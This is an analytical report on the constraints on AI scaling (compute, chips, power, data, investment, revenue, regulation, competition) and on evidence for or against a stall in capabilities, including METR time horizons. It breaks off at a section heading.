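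### Which computing is growing?

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest training run Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Companies reveal little about newer models, so the latest part of this trend is uncertain.

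Installed computing power is the combined capacity of all the world's AI chips, whatever they are used for. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. The computing power they sell each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

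The capacity to run models for users depends on memory and software as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year for the long tasks that AI agents carry out, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run by 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which the study judged feasible. It also estimated the largest run that each input would allow by 2030. The table uses the headroom formula to calculate when training compute would reach each of those limits if it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 onwards.

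| Input | Largest possible run by 2030 (operations) | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Late 2027 to late 2030 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Mid-2028 to mid-2033 |
| Time | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Late 2030 to early 2033 |

The highest estimate for power is a hundred times the lowest, yet the trend would cross that whole range in under three years.

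So far, training compute has grown faster than the study projected. The study started from Llama 3.1, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in mid-2024. Fourfold annual growth would have led to 1.6 × 10²⁶ a year later, but Grok 4 took about three times that. The study expected power to run short first and chips second. But chip production became a binding constraint in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

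### Chips and the memory beside them

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which stores the model close to the logic dies. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that AI chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

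Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could therefore get up to eight times as many dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. But nearly all growth in their supply of packaging and memory has to come from new production capacity.

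The packaging shortage delayed the growth of AI computing, but it also shows how quickly such shortages can ease. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. In 2024 it planned to expand capacity by 60% a year, but in 2025 it expanded by almost 90%.

Memory is now the tighter constraint. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. This shortage also looks like a delay, because manufacturers know how to make more memory but need years to build new factories.

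A lack of memory particularly affects the running of models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model from memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model that takes up about 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so each reading takes at least 0.9 milliseconds. Operators use each reading to produce a token for hundreds of users at once, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, and agents' conversations are long.

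In late 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced about 6 billion tokens a second from this model on tasks of medium length. Epoch AI estimated demand at 0.2 to 4 billion, growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year, so demand would overtake supply between mid-2026 and early 2029. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which fits the early end of that range. The capacity to run agents has since grown faster than 3.4-fold a year, which would make the date later.

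Epoch AI found hints that growth in chip sales had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Meanwhile, the total computing power of Google's AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Total chip sales are another way to check the 2024 study. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. If one company can get a fifth of the supply, total sales must reach about 100 million for it to have enough. Manufacturers sold roughly 13 million in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, taking the total past 100 million during 2027, well before the study's deadline.

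### Less energy per operation

Leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. Part of that gain came from using less precise numbers, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A number needs at least one bit, so even if models still worked at that precision, going from 4 bits to 1 could at most quadruple the speed. That equals about four years of progress at 40% a year.

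Smaller transistors also use less energy, but current lithography machines can shrink features by only another factor of 2.4. Better chip designs could partly compensate for this limit. If efficiency stopped improving, AI computing could keep growing, but every increase would need a proportional increase in electricity.

### How much would twice the power buy?

AIgazine reports an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres worldwide can draw about 30 gigawatts (GW). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes their power needs as roughly doubling every year. The IEA gives a lower growth figure, a 50% rise in electricity use in AI data centres in 2025.

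Suppose half of the 30 GW is in the United States. American power plants together produced 477 GW on average in 2023, which gives a headroom of 477/15, or about 32. That is five doublings, so at the faster rate AI would need the country's entire output after five years.

| Limit on power for American AI | Years left at 100% growth a year | Years left at 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 2.7 | 4.7 |
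| 200 GW | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 477 GW (all American output in 2023) | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 954 GW (twice that output) | 6.0 | 10.2 |

Doubling the country's electricity output would let AI computing grow for one more year at the faster rate, or for less than two more years at the slower rate.

Building power plants fast enough would become difficult long before AI used all the electricity. Going from 15 GW to 100 GW in five years means adding 17 GW a year. That pace has a precedent, since American companies added a net 25 GW of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010. But if demand doubled every year, AI would need another 240 GW in the fifth year alone, nearly as much as the net gas capacity added in that whole decade.

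Forecasters have quickly raised their power estimates for AI data centres. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated about 30 GW for American AI data centres in 2030. According to Modern Power Systems, a 2025 report by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, raised this to more than 50 GW. Ostrovsky projects 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

The IEA is much more cautious. It expects all the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW. Data centres seldom draw their full capacity, but that explains only part of the gap. The IEA thinks shortages have made faster growth less likely before 2030. But it repeatedly predicted a plateau in solar installations that never came, so its caution here doesn't settle the question.

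### Waiting for a connection

A developer who wants power from the grid needs a connection, and often new transmission lines. In 2024 new American power plants waited about five years on average to connect, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes only about two years to build. Many developers therefore plan to generate electricity on site from natural gas.

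Data centres that generate their own power need spare capacity, because turbines can fail and demand can swing by more than half of a site's capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre draws, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. By July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, but only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

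The grid has spare capacity outside peak hours. Ostrovsky reports that it could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down when demand is highest, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. That is almost as much as the growth projected for 2030. Operators would have to interrupt expensive chips at short notice, and they have yet to solve the technical problems.

Shortages of grid connections and turbines delay new AI computing, but companies can afford to end the delays. Epoch AI's study estimated that even in 2030, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips it supplied. However, if AI's demand for power keeps doubling every year and suppliers can't double what they build, the delays will add up to a slowdown. Even with no new power, operators could increase their computing by up to 40% a year by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

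A training run at a single site faces a tighter limit, because it can use only the power available there. The 2024 study started from the 27 megawatts used to train Llama 3.1. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger, but better chips, less precise numbers and longer training would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. Ostrovsky now estimates that a single run could need up to 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW. Companies can get around this limit by linking several data centres. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, which the study found fast enough for runs far larger than any planned for 2030.

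### Running out of text

In 2022 a group at Epoch AI predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) explains why that forecast was wrong. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock about five times larger. Models could also learn from the same text several times, which increased the effective stock by another factor of 2 to 5. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

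To get the most from a given amount of computing, developers increase the size of the model and the amount of text in the same proportion. If both grow 30-fold, training takes 900 times as many operations. Villalobos and colleagues used this rule to calculate that the stock of text would support a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times the size of Grok 4's. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would reach that size in mid-2028, the year they had forecast. Twice as much text would allow a run four times as large, which would delay the limit by about ten months.

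This calculation assumes that all the computing is used to learn from text. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this would bring the date forward. They can also enlarge the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would give gains equivalent to at most another hundredfold increase in training compute before progress levelled off.

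Of these inputs, human text comes closest to being a lasting limit, because the stock of it grows much more slowly than training compute. Whether it will limit AI depends on how well other data can replace it. Images and video could add roughly as much data as all the text on the web, though it is unclear how much they would improve a model's language skills.

Models can also write training text. If they do this freely, rare facts and styles gradually disappear from the data, and models trained on it get worse, a problem called model collapse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tries to prevent this by training a generator to stay faithful to human documents. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) accounts for the computing used to rewrite documents, which is a significant fraction of the computing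 needed to train on them and leaves less for training.

Epoch AI guessed in a 2024 study that good synthetic data would double the total computing a model needs. If computing grew fivefold a year, that would set developers back by only five months. The estimate was speculative, because nobody had yet shown that synthetic data worked for the largest models.

In programming and mathematics, developers can avoid the shortage of text more directly. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the successful attempts. The supply of such problems is very large, but each attempt uses computing power. In an early example, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computing power to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as to train the network itself.

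*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that this kind of training is unlikely to replace text, because it may mostly bring out abilities a model has already learned from text. It also predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as text runs out. But Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen more than twice as fast among models trained to reason as among others, so the training has at least helped developers get much more from the same text. It is less clear how well it works for tasks whose answers no program can check.

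### Longer runs and larger shares

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because companies train for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little sense, because a company that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one that started earlier. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. If everything else stayed the same, growth in training compute would then slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4).

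Processing time also limits training, but only at a larger scale. A model processes its training data in batches and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, so larger models take longer per batch. The 2024 study estimated that these delays would cap a nine-month run at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² operations unless engineers developed faster connections between chips or could use larger batches.

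The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered what would happen if they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's total tripled. Their share would reach 80% within five years. If the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year instead, which is the more recent figure, they would reach 80% in just over three years, in early 2029.

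No company can use more than 100% of the world's chips, so growth from taking a larger share must eventually stop. Once the leading companies reach that limit, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. Keeping up today's fourfold annual growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Otherwise growth would slow to around 2.5-fold a year, though computing power would still double every nine months.

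## Could money, demand, rules or market power slow AI?

Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, while each dollar buys about 49% more performance every year. To keep up that pace, buyers have to spend about 68% more each year (2.5/1.49). So far they have, but continued growth depends on investors, customers, governments and a small number of suppliers.

### How long can spending keep growing?

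*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They forecast a combined $720–740 billion for the whole year, up from roughly $250 billion in 2024. That is growth of about 71% a year, close to the required 68%, though the total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

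The midpoint, $730 billion, equals about 2.3% of American output or 0.6% of world output. The table shows the year in which these four companies' spending would first exceed larger shares of world output, assuming world output is $125 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The lowest growth rate is based on Fitzgerald's expectation of about $1 trillion in spending in 2027.

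| Share of world output | At 37% growth a year | At 71% | At 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 2% | 2031 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 5% | 2035 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 10% | 2037 | 2032 | 2032 |

The world invests only about a quarter of its output in homes, roads, factories and everything else. At the present growth rate, four companies would take two-fifths of that investment by 2032. That isn't plausible, so growth should slow within about five years even if AI is very profitable. It may slow as early as 2027. If the four companies' spending grows by 37% that year, purchases of computing power will double instead of growing 2.5-fold, unless other buyers make up the difference.

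The companies are also running short of spare cash. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Raising capital spending to $1 trillion a year would take another $270 billion a year, and most of that increase would have to come from higher earnings or outside investors.

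### Borrowing and circular deals

The Bank of England estimates that large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and expects borrowing to increase again in 2027 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). These bonds make up about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank's widest measure of the same companies' exposure is just over $4 trillion (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). This measure adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to existing debt, and is not an estimate of losses.

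In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system could spread more easily to others. It also finds that AI investment has supported global growth and that spillovers between markets have been limited so far, so it is warning about how bad a crash could be without forecasting one.

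Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which then spends $8 billion of it renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, points out that such deals make it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investments. Laboratories' revenue from their own customers is therefore better evidence of demand than cloud revenue.

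### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal's anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. This doesn't contradict the report, because the plateau began after the third quarter ended.

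Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to the Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). By Ehsan's figures, it was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. Revenue therefore grew 39% a month up to May, 11% a month over the next four months, and 14% in October. Growth has slowed a great deal, and Anthropic tells investors to expect it to slow further, perhaps sharply.

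These figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, so one busy month can inflate the result. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. The Futurum Group adds that Anthropic counts sales gross, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies reporting only their net share. Anthropic's accounting revenue is a firmer guide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $17 billion for the quarter, up 47% from the previous quarter, when revenue grew 144%.

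OpenAI's plateau looks more like a loss of ground to rivals than a fall in demand for AI. If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion through October, the two companies' combined total still grew by about 8% that month. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion deploying AI in 2026, more than four times the 2025 figure, though Menlo has invested in Anthropic and has an interest in high figures.

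Revenue still has to cover very large costs. Google expects its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its recent technical spending, to last six years. If the same split applies to all $730 billion of one year's spending, and the buildings last 20 years, that spending adds about $92 billion to annual costs, before electricity, staff or profit. Each further year of investment adds to those annual costs. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

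Investors are already favouring some AI laboratories over others. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that the company holds $130 billion. That would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, so a funding problem would probably slow OpenAI's expansion well before it ran out of money.

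### Do buyers still pay for the best model?

If AI models had overshot what most buyers need, the price premium for the strongest ones should be shrinking, as it did for small disk drives. Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to many models, publishes data that allow a rough test. The open-weight models it offers, which anyone can download and run, are mostly cheaper than the proprietary ones.

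The first two rows come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and its August edition, and the third comes from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column follows from the other two.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price per token of proprietary models, relative to open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | over 9 times |
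| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 times |

Buyers moved a large share of their work to cheap models, but customers who stayed with proprietary models still paid several times as much per token. Three months is too short a period to show a trend in this premium. The comparison also mixes different kinds of work, and not all proprietary models are at the frontier.

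Demand changed more clearly at OpenRouter, a similar service. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between early January and mid-November, paid use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell by 83%. OpenRouter also publishes a measure of price elasticity, or how strongly use responds to price. A price cut raises total spending when elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when elasticity is below 1. The measure dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four weeks, customers used 39% more tokens but spent about the same amount.

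If elasticity falls below 1, cheaper models will reduce revenue on OpenRouter. This is the closest thing to a sign of overshoot in the autumn data. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, and its figures leave out subscriptions and companies' direct purchases from laboratories.

Most of the recent fall in average prices probably came from buyers choosing cheaper models, including new ones. In overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), a daily record of list prices, 83% of paid models kept the same price all month, and the rest had 129 cuts and 123 increases.

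Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, looked for overshoot in about six weeks of OpenRouter data. Use of the most expensive tier rose by 2%, adjusted for a supplier's price cut that moved a popular model into a cheaper tier. Without that adjustment, use appeared to fall by 34%. The whole market grew by 68%, so the expensive tier still lost share, but buyers had not abandoned the tier. Selland concludes that the question is open, because data on what buyers choose don't show what their work requires. Answering it would require running the same business tasks on weak and strong models and recording the cheapest one that did each task well enough.

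Other evidence suggests that many buyers still want improvement. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's service have a half-life of about six weeks before customers move on, although some of the new models attract customers because they are cheaper. Anthropic lost about $600 million of quarterly revenue to price cuts and discounts, but its total quarterly revenue rose by more than $5 billion. If a disappointing model did hold back OpenAI's sales, its customers evidently care about quality. Models seem to perform well enough for buyers' routine work, but not for harder tasks such as programming.

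### Rules in force and rules proposed

The main American and European rules in force don't limit how capable a model can be or how much computing power a company may use to train it. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and to assess serious risks from the most powerful ones. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Complying costs little compared with a large training run. Unlike the changing rules for American nuclear reactors, these rules don't force companies to tear out what they have already built.

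The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls slow Chinese developers, but they affect who has computing power more than how much of it exists, because while chips are scarce, other customers can buy most of the ones China can't.

Some places, including several American towns and counties, also limit data centres. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to early 2022, and developers built many of them across the border in Malaysia instead. A local ban mostly moves construction elsewhere, unless so many places adopt one that developers run out of sites with enough power.

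The laboratories' plans for limiting capability are only proposals. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

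A binding agreement to limit AI could stop progress even if much more were technically possible, as the US ban on supersonic flight over land did. It would need a measure that laboratories couldn't game and a way to check that rivals were complying. Neither exists yet, so rules do little to slow AI at present, but governments could tighten them much sooner than developers could reach a physical limit.

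### Few suppliers, many rivals

AI computing depends heavily on ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and three memory manufacturers. Arrow's argument implies that such firms have less reason to improve, but their customers are looking for alternatives. Anthropic, for example, has committed to using up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips instead of relying only on Nvidia. Amazon competes with Nvidia in chip design, but both depend on TSMC to make their chips.

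High prices alone would have a limited effect. If a lack of competition doubled the price of AI chips, a given budget would buy half as many. At 2.5-fold growth a year, buyers would reach any given level of computing power about nine months later. An interruption at TSMC would be much more serious, because nobody could replace its output quickly.

Competition among laboratories is intense. On November 30, Google's models drew more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). A laboratory that stops improving can lose customers within weeks, so the complacency that Arrow described is unlikely.

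The greater risk may be the one Schumpeter described, that competition leaves too little profit to pay for research. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models limit what other developers can charge, even without winning most of the market. Meta gives away a model that will be good enough for many buyers and earns nothing directly from it. If free models keep catching up within months, a laboratory has only those months to recover the cost of each new model. So far, the premium buyers pay for proprietary models suggests this is enough time for Anthropic, but OpenAI's losses show it isn't enough for every laboratory.

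### What the railway crash left behind

Investors can lose money on a technology that continues to improve. In the 1840s, British investors put so much money into railways that spending on construction reached about 7% of national income in 1847. They had overestimated what the lines would earn. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and construction spending fell by about three-quarters within a few years. But the network roughly tripled in length between 1844 and 1850, and the number of passengers more than doubled.

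A similar crash in AI would slow the growth of computing power without reversing it, at least at first. The table starts from about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, a figure that assumes chip sales grow 2.5-fold this year. The table also assumes that performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, and it leaves out the retirement of old chips, which make up a small part of the total.

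| Yearly spending on AI chips from 2027 | End of 2027 (millions) | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 68% a year | 136 | 342 | 857 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 102 | 175 | 285 |
| Halves, then stays level | 78 | 114 | 169 |
| Falls by three-quarters, then stays level | 65 | 84 | 111 |

In the worst case, installed computing power would still double in three years, but that is a marked slowdown from the 16-fold growth expected on the present trend. The largest training runs might be affected more than total computing power, because some of the laboratories behind them depend on new investment. Performance per dollar might also improve more slowly, since chipmakers pay for research out of sales. But a glut would make existing chips cheaper to rent, which would help researchers and smaller companies.

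A long slump would do more damage to AI than to the railways. Victorian companies could run trains on the same routes for decades after their shareholders lost their money, but most of a data centre's cost is equipment that its owners expect to replace after about six years.

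## Are AI capabilities showing signs of a stall?

On tasks whose answers a program can check, AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before. One forecast dated the start of a slowdown to June 2025 and failed within a month of publication. Models are much weaker at work that needs judgement, and the record of their progress there is too short to show a trend. A slowdown in spending or computing power wouldn't show that models had stopped improving.

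### Scores that have to level off

Most AI tests, or benchmarks, report the share of questions a model answers correctly. The score can't exceed 100%, so it must level off if models keep improving. Suppose the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

If a test's difficulty is 4 and ability rises from 0 by two units a year, the yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score rises 38 points in the third year but only 10 in the fourth, even though ability grew by the same amount, so the plateau comes from the test rather than the technology.

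METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoids this ceiling by measuring how long tasks take humans. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes the method for a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software:

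1. METR times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and averages the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it lacked valid times and used an expert's figure.
2. Each model attempts the tasks several times without help, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success *p* on tasks that take people *t* minutes:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

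At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. If *α* is 3.6 and *β* is 0.6, that is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At 80% success the left side is 1.39, and the horizon drops to 13 minutes.

A 50% horizon mostly shows the task length at which a model can do about half of the tasks, not the length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed.

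*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR's original estimate, based on models since 2019, was a doubling every seven months.

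The time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can run out of tasks long enough to measure it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the test contained few tasks that long. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. For example, timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work.

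### A turning point in June 2025?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, so growth should already have been slowing when the paper appeared in February 2026.

The result depends heavily on fitting the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. If a curve doubles both an early model's 4-minute horizon and a later model's 120-minute horizon, the errors are 4 and 120 minutes. Least-squares fitting squares the errors, so the later model's error counts 900 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally. A fit to raw times therefore follows the last few models and almost ignores the early ones, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth. The last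 few points lay close to a straight line, so the nearly straight middle of an S-curve could fit them well. The inflection point also landed close to the present, as it has for other S-curves fitted to growing series.

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. The best horizon in June 2025 was probably under two hours, so an inflection point then would imply a ceiling below four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues didn't include, had already reached about five hours. Even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is above that ceiling.

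Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

$$\text{horizon} = \gamma_1 \times \text{base} \times (1 + \gamma_2 \times \text{reasoning})$$

The base term represents what an AI model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and AI models not trained to reason get only that term. Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve. Because the fitted model multiplies them, the horizon can keep growing almost exponentially as one levels off and the other starts to rise quickly, as in a chain of successor technologies. In the fit, the inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

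This forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. At the original seven-month doubling time, one hour in March 2025 becomes about five hours by July 2026. Reasoning would then be near its halfway point, so the model allows little more than one further doubling, to roughly ten hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, well above that, though it had changed the tasks. The model plateaus because it has no third component. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a new breakthrough would prevent the plateau, which makes their idea hard to refute even though this forecast was too low.

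They also acknowledge that they tested their curves on the data they used to fit them, that their two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that nobody has validated the multiplication. They considered continued exponential growth plausible but wanted to show that the evidence for it was fragile. That was a reasonable criticism of a trend based on 15 data points, but their S-curve predicted later results poorly.

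### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data, and found that difficulty for models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in this set. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

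Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all 12 measures they tried. Their estimates differed most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the time of GPT-4, and were nearly the same for the strongest models. They don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling.

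Among tasks longer than a day, there could be another range of lengths over which difficulty barely rises, in which case horizons would increase rapidly without much improvement in the models. If difficulty instead rises steeply with length, horizons could appear to stall while the models improve steadily.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the trend less than they affect the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If METR assigned better engineers to the harder tasks, it may have underestimated how long those tasks take, which would distort the doubling time too.

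Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" therefore depends partly on the measure. A forecast about METR's horizon is still meaningful, but this problem limits what we can infer from it about capability in general.

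### Faster since models learned to reason

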